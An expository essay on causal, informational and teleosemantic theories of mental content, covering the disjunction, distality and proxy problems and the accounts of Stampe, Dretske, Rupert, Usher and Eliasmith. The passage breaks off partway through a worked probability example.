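# What Internal States Represent: Causal, Reliability-Based and Teleosemantic Theories of Content

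## Why an internal state is about one thing and not another

Thoughts, perceptions and memories are about things. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a fear of snakes is about snakes. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, or "aboutness", the plainer word used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. A thought presumably depends on something like a pattern of firing in a group of neurons, and it is hard to see how something physical could be about snakes when a liver, which is also physical, is not about anything. Causal, reliability-based and teleosemantic theories are attempts to explain aboutness through ordinary facts about how an internal state connects with the world: what causes it, how reliably it occurs with some outside condition, and what function it or the mechanisms around it have acquired through evolution or learning.

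A woman walking home at dusk sees a fox on the far side of a field and takes it for a dog. The fox has triggered R, the brain state that dogs usually trigger. The content of R is what it represents to be the case. If that content is that a dog is there, R is a misrepresentation, because it has occurred although the condition it represents does not hold. If the content is that a dog or a distant fox is there, R is accurate and the woman has made no mistake. Her neurons fire in the same way on either reading, so examining them alone will not settle which content R has.

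### Two questions about representation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two things a theory might explain. The first is why a state represents anything at all. Stomach acid rises when food arrives, for example, and someone could reasonably ask whether the acid level represents food or only responds to it. The second is why a state that does represent has the content it has, such as "dog" rather than "dog or distant fox". A complete theory would explain both, but most of the debate between the theories has been about the second.

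The possibility of error connects the question of what a state represents to the question of whether it represents at all. Whether a belief is true depends on both its content and how the world is. Many philosophers also hold that a state that could not misrepresent anything would not be a representation. On that view, a theory that assigns contents so that R is always true gets R's content wrong and also undermines the claim that R represents.

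### Meaning that can be false

The word "mean" has different senses in "smoke means fire" and "a word means something", and Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, gave the standard way of telling them apart. It is inconsistent to say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles", because the spots did not mean measles if he didn't have it. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but a passenger can consistently add that it is half empty and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the first sort of meaning natural and the second non-natural. He preferred these labels to the older contrast between natural and conventional signs because some gestures have non-natural meaning without resting on any convention, and words have it but are not signs.

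Beliefs and perceptions can be false, so their content is like the meaning of a bell rung to signal that a bus is full, which can also be false. This is a problem for theories that base content on tracking, where a state varies reliably with some condition. The rings in a tree stump track the tree's age, and they mean it in the natural sense, but natural meaning cannot be false. A tracking theory therefore has to explain how content that can be false arises from natural meaning.

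The distinction between derived and underived meaning is independent of Grice's. The sign "%" means percent, and a red octagon at a junction means stop, because people have settled on using them that way, so their meaning is derived, or conventional. Thoughts do not seem to get their content like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that people could think about percentages before anyone agreed on a sign for them, that infants appear to represent a good deal before they understand language, and that thinking animals seem to have evolved before systems of communication did. The content of thought therefore seems underived as well as non-natural. This combination makes the problem hard, because smoke and tree rings have underived meaning that cannot be false, while the symbols of a formal logic have meaning that can be false but that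 somebody gave them.

Grice explained the non-natural meaning of what people say and do. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a belief in her hearers, partly through their recognizing that intention. Even if this explanation works for signals such as bus bells, it cannot be extended to thought, because an intention is itself a state with content that also needs explaining.

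Theories of content work under a restriction that Fodor (1984) stated in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. A theory should take the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C is stated without words for meaning, reference, truth, belief, intention or anything similar. Without the restriction, the theory would be circular, and it would leave untouched the worry that prompted it, that meaning might have no place in the natural order. The restriction is easy to break by accident. Saying that a thermometer's column represents temperature because that is what a thermometer is for breaks it, since a thermometer is for measuring temperature because somebody intended it to be. Likewise, saying that R means "dog" because a teacher wanted the pupil to learn about dogs explains R's content by the content of the teacher's wants. Fodor allowed that biology might supply purposes that nobody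 intended, and theories of selected functions try to show how it does.

Keeping to the permitted vocabulary is a minimum requirement, and Robert Cummins complains in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, that it is too easy to meet. Suppose someone asks what caloric is (the fluid that scientists once took heat to be) and is told that it is whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. That answer is not circular, and it picks something out, but it explains nothing. A theory of content could likewise pick out the right mechanism in the brain without explaining content.

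### The crude causal theory

Causation is as natural a relation as any, and it avoids two problems with the earlier suggestion that a representation resembles what it represents, as a picture does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first problem with an example from Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern discussion. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy just as well, but it is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. It would still be of her if it had come out looking like nobody. The second problem, raised by Fodor, is that resemblance runs both ways. A dog resembles its portrait as much as the portrait resembles the dog, but the dog doesn't represent the portrait.

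The simplest theory to build on this is that R means whatever causes R. Fodor named it the crude causal theory. In 1987 he gave a stricter version, quoted by Cummins, in which a symbol expresses a property if, by natural law, "all and only instances of the property cause tokenings of the symbol". A tokening is a single occurrence of the symbol. Nobody accepts the theory, as Garson remarks in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, but it matters because later theories have to avoid its failures.

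The theory that an internal state means whatever causes it fails worst in explaining error. If the theory is true, then in the case of the woman in the field, foxes at dusk are among the things R means, because a fox caused R. A fox was there, so R was true. The same reasoning applies to any proposed error, because the supposedly wrong cause becomes part of R's content simply by causing R. Fodor's 1984 paper puts the difficulty in general terms. Only what actually happens can cause anything, so if S causes R, then S obtains. If S is also the condition under which R is true, then R is true. A theory that assigns truth conditions through causes therefore seems able to assign only conditions that actually hold.

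Treating the fox as a fluke and tying content to the typical cause does not exclude foxes from R's content, because a disjunction is always at least as probable, given R, as either of its parts. In an invented example, dogs cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of R, and distant foxes cause the other 5. The probability that a dog is there, given R, is then 0.95, while the probability that a dog or a distant fox is there is 1. A theory that gives R the content most probable given R will therefore keep choosing the longer disjunction. Saying that the route from foxes to R is unreliable doesn't help much either. Cummins observes that the route becomes reliable once it is described in enough detail, since a fox in that light, at that distance and at that angle will produce R every time. Some errors are also systematic. A person who always takes shrews for mice has a dependable connection from shrews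 to the state that ought to mean "mouse".

The word "all" in Fodor's formula causes a different problem. Most dogs never cause R in any given person, because no one meets most dogs. But without "all", the theory doesn't explain why R means "dog" rather than, say, "brown dog" if the woman has met only brown dogs. Fodor thought this problem was deeper than the one with "only", but philosophers have worked far more on "only" and how to exclude the wrong causes.

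### Four unwanted causes

The most familiar causes of R other than dogs are things that look like dogs. Foxes in poor light cause R, and wolves, stuffed dogs and papier-mâché dogs may too. They cause R because they look like dogs, so one might try to exclude them from what R represents by treating their power to cause R as in some way secondary.

That hope does not extend to causes such as drugs and electrodes. A dose of LSD, a brain tumour or a well-placed microelectrode might activate the same neurons when nothing like a dog is nearby. These causes act on the brain directly, so their effect doesn't depend on how dogs look or on the person's ability to recognize one. No one wants to conclude that R therefore means "dog or electrode".

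If somebody asks the woman, "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", the question causes her to think of a dog. Unlike the other cases, this one involves no false belief, since she has not mistaken the question for a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* concludes that explaining false belief and excluding unwanted causes are not quite the same task, though writers often treat them as one. A theory could account for every error without explaining why R does not mean "dog or question about Fido".

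The fourth unwanted cause is an intermediate step between the dog and R, and it is present even when perception works properly. Light from a dog forms an image on the retina, the retina sends signals along the optic nerve, and these lead to R. The retinal image is as much a cause of R as the dog is. When someone hears a dog bark, the movements of the eardrum and the small bones behind it are also causes of R. A theory cannot exclude these intermediate causes by considering only good conditions, because good conditions for seeing a dog include a clear retinal image of it.

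### Three problems

Writers have often called all four cases the disjunction problem. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* uses that name for only one difficulty and distinguishes a second, which is clearer. A third difficulty, which neither of these covers, needs its own name.

The disjunction problem is to explain why R means "dog" and not "dog or fox at a distance", when both animals cause R. Roche and Sober call it synchronic because the two candidate contents concern the same moment and differ only in logical strength: if a dog is there, then a dog or a fox is there. The woman at dusk is wrong if R means "dog" but right if it means "dog or fox at a distance".

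The distality problem concerns a series of events:

earlier causes → dog → retinal image → R

Conditions in the outside world, such as the dog, are distal, and conditions close to R in the causal chain, such as the image, are proximal. The problem is to explain why R means the dog and not an earlier or later link. It arises even when the dog is nearby in good light and there is no error to explain. It is hard to doubt that people represent distal things. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and this would make no sense if she were representing a pattern of firings in her retinas. Roche and Sober object to any theory that rules out all beliefs about the outside world, or all false beliefs. They do not require every belief to be about the outside world or to be capable of falsehood.

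The third difficulty is the problem of correlated proxies, which are properties that R responds to and that usually, though not necessarily, accompany another candidate for R's content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog comes near and make the rabbit freeze. The animal that sets them off is a dog, a predator, and a thing with a certain shape and gait. All three descriptions fit the same object at the same link in the causal chain, so deciding that the neurons represent the dog rather than the retinal image leaves open which description gives their content. Garson calls the choice between links the horizontal problem and the choice between properties of a single object the vertical problem. Philosophers have debated the vertical problem mostly through the example of a frog, asking whether the state that makes it snap at a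 fly means "fly", "small dark moving thing" or "food".

Proxies raise a problem beyond the disjunction problem, because it remains even when there are no false alarms. A stuffed dog has the shape without being a dog, but if the rabbits' world contained no stuffed dogs, foxes or wolves, the shape would occur only with dogs, and dogs only with the shape. The neurons would never give a false alarm, yet it would still be an open question whether they represent the shape or the dog.

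The three problems interact, and a proposal that solves one often fails on another. Dogs produce many different retinal images, so no single image is a good candidate for what R means. A long disjunction of images is a better candidate, and a theory that excludes foxes from R's content may still fail to exclude "image 1 or image 2 or image 3 or ...".

### What the theories try to cover

Schulte's *Mental Content* (2023) discusses causal, informational and teleological theories alongside structuralist theories, the phenomenal intentionality approach, which starts from conscious experience, and intentional stance theory, as well as views that deny that mental content exists or explains anything. Most causal theorists don't claim to give a complete theory of thought. They offer only sufficient conditions, so a state that meets them has the content in question, but other states may get their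 content in some other way. Roche and Sober, for instance, deal only with perceptual beliefs, such as the belief a person forms on seeing a dog. Teleological theories usually try to explain what a state refers to, and leave aside the different ways in which people may think of the same thing.

Causal theories need something more to explain representations of numbers and unicorns and the meanings of logical words. The addition function is an abstract object and, like negation, cannot cause anything, so representations of them may depend on their connections with other representations. Unicorns would be causes if they existed. A theorist can say that the thought of a unicorn is built from representations of a horse and a horn, each with an ordinary causal history, or that a law could link the property of being a unicorn with the internal state R even though nothing has the property. The appeal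 to laws fails for Vulcan, a nonexistent planet that astronomers once believed in, because laws relate properties and Vulcan was supposed to be an individual.

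## Reliable indication under good conditions

One way to improve the crude causal theory is to let only the causes that operate under good conditions determine R's content. Someone who sees an animal close up in daylight is unlikely to mistake a fox for a dog. If only encounters like that determine what R means, a fox at dusk can cause R without becoming part of its content. Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske developed theories of this kind. Stampe relied on good conditions for producing R, and Dretske relied on a period of learning. Fodor later called such theories "type 1", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on teleological theories, because they pick out the situations in which only the right causes can produce R and let those situations determine R's content.

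### Stampe's fidelity conditions

Judy's presence in front of the camera explains why the photograph is of her and not her identical twin, but not how it represents her. Faulty film might give her green hair, and the photograph would then still be of Judy but misrepresent her. Stampe's 1977 paper explains this by how the features of a representation depend on the features of its object. The colour of Judy's hair affects the colour of a patch on the print. On this account, the print represents her hair as having whatever colour would have produced that patch if the camera and film had been working properly.

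Stampe used the term "fidelity conditions" for the conditions under which a representation is accurate. He proposed that the content of a representation R is the state of affairs that would cause R if those conditions held. When they do not hold, something else can cause R, so R can misrepresent.

Stampe used the example of tree rings. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year. Suppose a twelve-year-old tree added no ring during one year of severe drought, so its stump has eleven. Eleven years of growth in normal weather would have produced those rings, so the stump wrongly represents the tree as eleven years old. Stampe's account therefore allows for error, whereas in Grice's natural sense of "mean" the rings could not have meant anything false.

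The proposal treats the woman at dusk similarly. In good light and at close range, a dog would cause R and a fox would not, so R means "dog" and she has made a mistake. The proposal also excludes drugs and electrodes from R's content, because a brain under their influence is not in good condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who confuses dogs with foxes even in good light may have no representation of dogs, only one of the wider family that includes both. The proposal does less well with the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes people think of dogs even in normal conditions.

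### What good conditions leave open

Under good conditions, the retinal image is still a candidate for what R represents, and so is the long disjunction of all the images that dogs produce. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, points out that the many inputs leading to one belief may share no physical property, only the information they carry. A defender of the good-conditions theory can use this to rule out each individual image, but not the disjunction, because one of the images occurs whenever a dog causes R by sight.

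Another difficulty is that the good conditions themselves help to cause R. When a dog causes R in good light, the light contributes too. Only dogs in good light cause R in those conditions, so R might mean "dog in good light" rather than "dog". The natural reply is that people have no trouble separating what an instrument measures from what it needs to work. A voltmeter needs clean terminals, but a reading of zero means that there is no voltage, not that there is either no voltage or some corrosion. Fodor accepts this about voltmeters but objects that we know it only because we know what voltmeters are for. He compares a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. If either temperature is held fixed, the diameter tracks the other. Nobody made the coin to measure anything, and there seems to be no reason to say that it represents one temperature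 while the other is merely a background condition.

The most damaging objection to Stampe's account of error is that even if R means "dog" in good light, this leaves open what R means at dusk, when dogs and distant foxes both cause it. R could equally mean "dog" by day and "dog or fox" at dusk, in which case the woman is right. Good conditions are supposed to exclude error, so if R's content shifts whenever conditions get worse, error is impossible under any conditions.

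Stampe mentioned that wood-boring insects might produce rings in a tree. Fodor asks why those marks should misrepresent the tree's age when they could correctly represent the insects' damage. He also asks why they count as rings at all. Wind could trace the shape of an English sentence in sand, but the marks would not be a false sentence, because nobody wrote them. That reason depends on a writer's intentions, which a causal theory cannot use.

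Stampe can reply that his proposal already concerns what would happen in other conditions. Even when R occurs at dusk, a dog would have caused it if the light had been good, and on his view that is enough for R to mean "dog". Fodor answers that such conditionals show only what R would have represented in good conditions, not what it represents now. Stampe could define the two as the same, which would keep content constant. But he would still need a reason to use good light to determine what R means at dusk, rather than using dusk to determine what it means by day.

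A purpose would give a reason to count some conditions as good. If something in nature produced rings in order to record a tree's age, even badly formed rings would be supposed to record it. In 1984 Fodor favoured an account based on natural purposes of this kind. Since tree rings have no such purpose, he concluded that they represent only through the interests of people who look at them. Stampe also expected to define fidelity conditions for living things in terms of proper functioning.

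Even with purposes added, the theory still implies that R cannot be false when everything is as it should be. For beliefs, this comes close to verificationism, the view that truth is what people would believe in ideal conditions for finding out. Fodor saw this and said we should simply accept it if a workable theory requires it. But it seems hard to accept when, for example, someone with healthy eyes sees a perfect replica of a dog in broad daylight. Either R is true of the replica, or the conditions were not good. If the only thing wrong with the conditions was that they led to a false belief, then "good" means "such that R is true", and the theory is circular.

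### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske began with information, where Stampe had begun with a causal relation between R and its object. He took the idea from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information passes along a channel on average. A theory of content needs to know which information a particular signal carries, and for this he offered a definition:

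R carries the information that S if and only if P(S given R and k) = 1 and P(S given k alone) < 1.

In the original version, k stood for whatever the receiver already knew about the possibilities. For instance, if a chess player knows that a knight is on one of two squares, the news that it is not on one carries the information that it is on the other. But knowledge is itself a state with content, so a theory of content cannot assume it. In the modified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, k stands only for background conditions. Because P(S given k alone) must be below 1, R carries the information that S only if k did not already make S certain.

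The probabilities must reflect lawful dependence, not coincidence. In Dretske's example, the thermometer in his room reads 72°F, and another person's room is at the same temperature. The thermometer carries information only about his room, because it would have read differently if his room had been warmer or colder, but not if the other room had been. Like natural meaning, information as defined here cannot be false, because if P(S given R and k) is 1, then S holds whenever R occurs in those conditions. Dretske therefore still had to explain how R could come to have a content that is sometimes false.

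He gave three reasons for demanding a probability of 1:

- Suppose 0.9 were enough. R might make each of two facts 0.91 probable and so carry the information that each holds. If the facts are independent, the probability that both hold is about 0.83, so R would carry each piece of information but not the two together.
- Information should survive copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. With a threshold of 0.9 and two links at 0.91, the probability across the whole chain can fall below the threshold, and the information disappears although no link has lost it.
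- Any lower threshold would be arbitrary, and it would break the connection between information and knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, a person who draws one without looking doesn't know that it is red.

If distant foxes cause 5 of every 100 occurrences of R, as in the earlier example, P(dog given R) is only 0.95, so R does not meet the requirement for carrying the information that a dog is there. It carries only the information that a dog or a distant fox is there.

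### Channel conditions

Many readers will object that hardly anything in nature has a probability of 1. Senses and instruments sometimes fail, so if information requires certainty, R may carry almost no information. Dretske replies with the example of a measuring instrument. Its spring could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere with it. Engineers ignore these possibilities when they work out how much information the pointer carries. If they counted every logical possibility, they would have to treat every signal as noise. Dretske compares this to calling a refrigerator empty although it contains air and dust, which do not count as things for that purpose. He calls the stable circumstances that people hold fixed in this way channel conditions, and he sets the probability of departures from them at 0.

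This makes a probability of 1 attainable, but only after someone has decided which possibilities to ignore. Dretske admits "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in that decision and thinks that everyday talk of knowledge contains the same element. The element causes more trouble in a theory of content. If the channel conditions exclude foxes at dusk, R carries the information that a dog is there, but if they don't, R carries only the information that a dog or a distant fox is there. The theory therefore needs a way of choosing channel conditions that does not depend on what people take R to mean. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, Suppes thinks that requiring a probability of 1 is a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Later theories drop the requirement.

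Channel conditions also partly answer the worry about "dog in good light". If good light is a channel condition, it is certain before R occurs, so R does not carry the information that the light is good. But the condition that there is a dog in good light still satisfies both parts of the definition, since no one could be certain beforehand that a dog would be there. Once the light is fixed, "dog" and "dog in good light" always have the same probability, so the definition cannot distinguish them.

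### Digital coding

R carries many pieces of information at once. If it carries the information that a dog is there, it also carries the information that an animal is there, and that a dog or a fox is there. Dretske needed a way to pick one of these as R's content. In Dretske (1981), the part of his book reprinted in *Sensation and Perception*, he distinguishes two ways of carrying information. R carries the information that a thing is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about that thing. It carries all its less specific information about the thing in analog form. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries the information that the cup has coffee in it in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like.

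Dretske illustrates the conversion from analog to digital with a speedometer that shows any whole speed from 0 to 99 mph and triggers one of four tones. The third tone sounds whenever the speed is between 25 and 49 mph. At 43 mph, the pointer carries the information "43 mph" in digital form and "25 to 49 mph" in analog form, while the tone carries "25 to 49 mph" in digital form. If all speeds are equally likely, the pointer carries about 6.6 bits of information and this tone carries 2. The tone classifies speeds by discarding the differences between them, such as the difference between 32 and 43 mph. On this view, learning a concept means learning to discard information in the right way. A child with sharp eyes may take in more information about a daffodil than her nearsighted teacher does, but she cannot yet extract from it the fact that the flower is a daffodil.

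Digital coding reverses the bias towards disjunctions found in theories that assign the most probable content. Dretske's theory assigns the most specific of the contents whose probability is 1, so it assigns "dog" rather than "dog or fox" if both qualify. If foxes also cause R in the relevant conditions, the probability of "dog" is below 1, and the most specific content left is "dog or fox".

The method doesn't solve the distality problem either. Suppose R occurs only when the retina has one of a certain set of images, and under the channel conditions only dogs produce those images. R then carries information about the dog by carrying information about the retina. Dretske's definition excludes the retina by comparing only pieces of information about the same thing, but this helps only if something else has already settled that R is about the dog.

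### The learning period

Dretske allowed for error by distinguishing what a type of state is for from what a single occurrence of it does. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and a patch of blue put in the wrong place still means water. Dretske thought that brain states acquire such roles during learning, without anyone assigning them. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's mistakes until some state in the child's brain responds to the information that something is a bird. If an airplane later triggers the same state, the child falsely believes that it is a bird.

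Fodor objects that learning has no clear end. On Dretske's theory, an occurrence of R can be false only if it comes after the learning that shaped R's content. There would have to be a moment when training stops and real use begins, but children go on using words and being corrected for years. The best reply is that the boundary can be vague. Some of a toddler's early thoughts may be neither definitely true nor definitely false, and that is not obviously a mistake in the theory. Fodor doubts that an idealized learning period could be precise enough to support the difference between truth and falsity. He also objects that the theory leaves no room for false innate representations, although Dretske's book did allow natural selection to shape innate concepts.

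Even a sharp boundary would leave a more serious problem. A child might learn to recognize dogs from fifty dogs and fifty cats, all seen close up and by day. By the end of training, R occurs for every dog and for none of the cats. The next evening she sees a fox across a field, and it causes R. A dog was present every time R occurred during training, so P(dog given R) seems to be 1. P(dog or distant fox given R) is also 1, but digital coding selects "dog" because it is more specific. The R caused by the fox is then false, as Dretske wants.

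This reasoning counts only the animals that the child actually met, but information depends on lawful connections, which cover what would have happened as well as what did. Fodor asks what would have happened if the child had met a fox during training. Her brain was much the same on the last day of training as it was the next evening, so a distant fox at dusk would have caused R then too. Training therefore connected R with "dog or distant fox". If such foxes were possible during training, P(dog given R) was below 1, and R never carried the information that something was a dog. The R she had that evening means "dog or distant fox", and it is true.

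The choice between "dog" and "dog or fox" depends on whether we count the fox that the child could have met but didn't. Dretske cannot easily ignore it, because he relies on unmet cases himself. All the water that a child learns from contains oxygen, so he has to explain why she acquires the concept of water and not of oxygen. He answers that she would not respond to rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. But she would respond to a fox, so the same test wrongly gives her the concept "dog or fox". Fodor adds that Dretske had accepted disjunctive contents elsewhere. Dretske thought that if a planet had two substances that both passed for water, a person who had learned from samples of only one would have a concept covering both.

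Dretske could exclude the fox by treating daylight and close range as channel conditions of the training. R would then carry the information "dog" while the child was learning. But this brings back Stampe's good conditions and the objections to them. R might have meant "dog in good light", and nothing yet explains why R should keep its daytime meaning the next evening.

Dretske could appeal to one more difference between dogs and foxes. If a fox had caused R during training, the teacher would have corrected the child, but she would not have done so for a dog. Fodor raises this reply on Dretske's behalf and rejects it because the correction depends on the teacher's intentions, which a theory of content cannot appeal to. A defender can answer that correction doesn't require a teacher. An animal loses meals when it flees from harmless things and gets bitten when it fails to flee from dangerous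 ones. In his later work, Dretske made such consequences central, arguing that conditioning can give R the function of indicating something.

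## Degrees of statistical dependence

Dretske required P(S given R) to be 1, partly because any lower threshold seemed arbitrary. Several later theories need no threshold because they compare probabilities. On these theories, R represents the condition with which it has the strongest statistical connection. Even the strongest connection can be imperfect, so something else can cause R, in which case R is false.

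A statistical connection can be measured in two directions. Forward reliability, P(R given S), is how often R occurs when S holds. Backward reliability, P(S given R), is how often S holds when R occurs. The two can differ greatly. A smoke alarm that goes off in every fire and also whenever someone burns toast has a forward reliability of 1 for fire, but in a house with burnt toast every week and one fire in thirty years, its backward reliability is close to 0.

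### Rupert's most efficient cause

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, uses a version of forward reliability. His theory covers representations of natural kinds, which are categories that the sciences find in nature, such as gold or horses. On his view, R represents the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing R in a given person. He measures efficiency by a success rate:

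success rate of kind K for R = (times Ks have caused R) ÷ (times Ks have caused any representation at all)

Horses may cause only 5% of a person's thoughts of horses, because most of those thoughts come from conversation or from other thoughts. But when a horse makes her think of anything, she nearly always thinks of a horse, and Rupert puts this success rate at 99% or more. A cow on a dark night may cause the same internal state, R, but most cows make her think of cows, so their success rate for R is very low. R therefore means "horse", and it is false when the cow causes it. The success rate is not quite the same as P(R given S), because it leaves out horses that she never notices.

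The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with an imaginary log of someone's encounters with three kinds of thing. The first kind caused R in 4 of 6 encounters, the second in 3 of 3, and the third in 1 of 4. On this theory, R represents the second kind because it has the highest rate, so the five of R's eight occurrences that were caused by the other kinds are false. On a theory based on backward reliability, R would represent the first kind, which caused R most often.

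The log contains only what actually happened, so an electrode that would trigger R is irrelevant unless someone has used it. Rupert also considers the heart, which contributes to every thought because a person could not think without it. Only a tiny share of its effects are occurrences of R, so its success rate for R is low. Questions are harder to exclude as the content of R. A small child may think of a pig nearly every time she hears "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but often fail to recognize a real pig. If questions are a natural kind, as the encyclopedia supposes, the theory implies that her R means the question rather than the pig.

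Rupert's theory depends on the restriction to natural kinds more than it may seem to. Comparing success rates is enough to exclude "horse or cow", because the rate for a mixed group is an average of the rates for its members, and cows bring the average down. But a cow seen in certain exact conditions may cause R every time, like the fox in Cummins's objection. "Cow in those conditions" would then have a higher success rate than "horse", and so would "horse or cow in those conditions". Rupert accepts that his theory could not solve the disjunction problem if categories like these were candidates for what R represents.

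He gives two reasons for excluding them. First, he sees the task as connecting internal states with the kinds that other sciences already recognize, and no science recognizes cows on dark nights as a kind. Second, he argues that psychologists explain more when they assume that thoughts about natural kinds are about uniform kinds. These are fair reasons for leaving strange categories out of a theory about gold and horses, but they don't help with representations of things that are not natural kinds, such as chairs.

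The restriction to natural kinds also excludes tigers that look especially like tigers, which have a higher success rate than tigers in general but are not a natural kind. When several kinds have nearly equal rates, well above all the others, Rupert allows R to refer to all of them. He needs this rule for cases like "jade", a name that people gave to two different minerals before they could tell them apart.

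Rupert intends the theory only for representations whose reference does not depend on the person's intentions. An adult who thinks about horses probably intends to refer to a particular sort of animal, and that intention already has content. Rupert's best candidate for a representation the theory covers is an infant's early representation of objects.

### Usher's two conditions

Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, works with mutual information, a measure from the mathematical theory of communication. For a single state R and a single condition S, it is:

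MI(R; S) = log₂ [P(R and S) ÷ (P(R) × P(S))]

The result is 0 if R and S are independent and positive if each makes the other more probable. The fraction in brackets equals P(R given S) ÷ P(R), and also P(S given R) ÷ P(S). Dividing by P(S) stops a condition from scoring well just because it is common. For example, there is nearly always air in the room whether or not R occurs, so R carries almost no information about whether there is air.

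Usher's theory uses the measure twice. R represents S if and only if:

1. P(R given S) is higher than P(R given S′) for every other condition S′, and
2. P(S given R) is higher than P(S given R′) for every other internal state R′.

The logarithms and denominators drop out because they do not affect which value is higher. Condition 1 compares possible causes of R, while condition 2 compares R with other internal states. Artiga and Sebastián explain why both are needed in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. Suppose one brain state responds to mammals in general, but dogs trigger it more reliably than any other mammal does. It satisfies condition 1 for "dog". But if the brain also has a state that responds to dogs in particular, that state is better evidence of a dog, so condition 2 prevents the mammal state from meaning "dog".

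On Usher's account, a state represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, which may not include its actual cause. If 90% of dogs and 10% of foxes cause R, R can represent dogs and be false when a fox causes it. Unlike Dretske, Usher doesn't have to exclude the fox from the conditions that fix content.

### Eliasmith and neural codes

Chris Eliasmith, who works in computational neuroscience, proposes that R refers to the set of causes on which it has the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". The last phrase makes error possible, because a fox can cause R one evening even though R depends more on dogs than on foxes over the whole range of conditions. Roche and Sober interpret the measure of dependence as P(R given S) ÷ P(R). Since P(R) is the same for every candidate, on their interpretation R again refers to the condition with the highest forward reliability.

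Eliasmith wants to consider both directions. An experimenter who shows an animal a stimulus and records its neurons learns P(R given S), which he calls the observer's perspective. The animal has only the firing of its neurons to go on, so the relevant probability from its perspective is P(S given R). In *Neurosemantics and Categories*, Eliasmith (2005) complains that neuroscientists often stop once they know which neurons fire when a subject sees a dog. He argues that the firing represents the dog only if information about the dog can also be decoded from it.

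Decoding can yield more than one candidate for what a group of neurons represents. For example, some neurons in the parietal lobe respond to how far an object lies to the left or right, and one could decode both the object's position, x, and its square, x², from their firing. Eliasmith argues that they represent x, because everything else that can be decoded from them is a function of x, and because position is a standard quantity in science while position squared is not. Like Rupert, he relies on the sciences to narrow down the candidates before he can use statistics to choose between them.

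In *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, Weissglass (2020) uses information theory to build another causal theory, which he presents as a solution to the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction.

### Bees and drone flies

The drone fly is harmless, but it looks and flies like a honeybee, and predators that avoid bees avoid it too. Artiga and Sebastián use it to argue that statistical theories allow too little error. Suppose a predator has a state R that makes it leave an insect alone. Of the insects it meets, 40% are bees and 60% are drone flies, and each sort causes R equally often:

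P(R given bee) = P(R given drone fly) = 0.6

Bayes' theorem then gives the backward reliability for bees:

P(bee given R) = (0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.60 = 0.4

If R means "bee", it is false three times out of five. That seems possible, because an animal could gain from avoiding bees even if it missed a lot of harmless food. But Usher's first condition requires bees to cause R more reliably than drone flies do, and the two are equally reliable, so R cannot represent bees. When most bee-like insects are harmless, predators may also do well to attack them, and bees may then evolve to look less like their mimics. Drone flies would then cause R more reliably than bees do, and the first condition would favour "drone fly".

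The theory fails here because drone flies mimic bees so well that they are just as likely to cause R, not because R is often false. If bees caused R 65% of the time and drone flies 60%, R would satisfy the first condition for bees and still be false 58% of the time. Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories make content depend on how common things are, as if one could change what a frog's state represents by killing some bees. This objection doesn't apply to the first condition, since killing bees would change neither of the figures of 0.6. It could affect only the second condition, which depends partly on how often R and its rivals occur.

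A defender can accept that a predator in this position represents drone flies. Rupert considers a similar case, in which males of another species trigger a female's mating response more efficiently than males of her own species do. If mating with them does her little harm, he thinks it unclear that her state represents only her own males, and he asks for an argument that it does. Artiga and Sebastián reply that a predator that took an insect for a drone fly would have every reason to eat it. This one holds back, which makes sense only if R means "bee" or perhaps "dangerous animal". The female's response would be just as hard to explain if her state did not represent males of her own species.

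Their answer is convincing, but it depends on what R makes the animal do as well as on what R correlates with. Someone who wants to use only correlations could suggest that R means "bee-looking thing". That may be right for a simple predator, but people can think about bees, and they could presumably still do so where most of the insects they took for bees were drone flies. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, nevertheless maintains that statistical relations and success at categorizing can explain misrepresentation without appeal to biological functions.

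Usher's conditions also rule out some ordinary relations between states and contents, because each condition selects only one candidate. Two different mixtures of light can look exactly the same to the human eye, and the resulting brain state seems to represent either mixture. But if one mixture causes the state slightly more often, the first condition excludes the other. The second condition similarly excludes all but one of the states that seem to represent the same thing. A person may follow a moving object by both sight and hearing, but if the visual state is slightly better evidence of the object's path, the auditory state doesn't represent the path at all.

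Under Rupert's rule about nearly equal rates, both mixtures of light would be represented, but so would both bees and drone flies. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that the statistics cannot distinguish a state that represents two kinds of thing from a state that regularly misrepresents one of them.

### A dog, its look and R

Comparing probabilities makes the distality problem worse. Suppose that a dog, D, produces a certain look, L, which is a pattern of light at the eye, and that the look produces R:

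D → L → R

The following figures are invented:

- P(D) = 0.2
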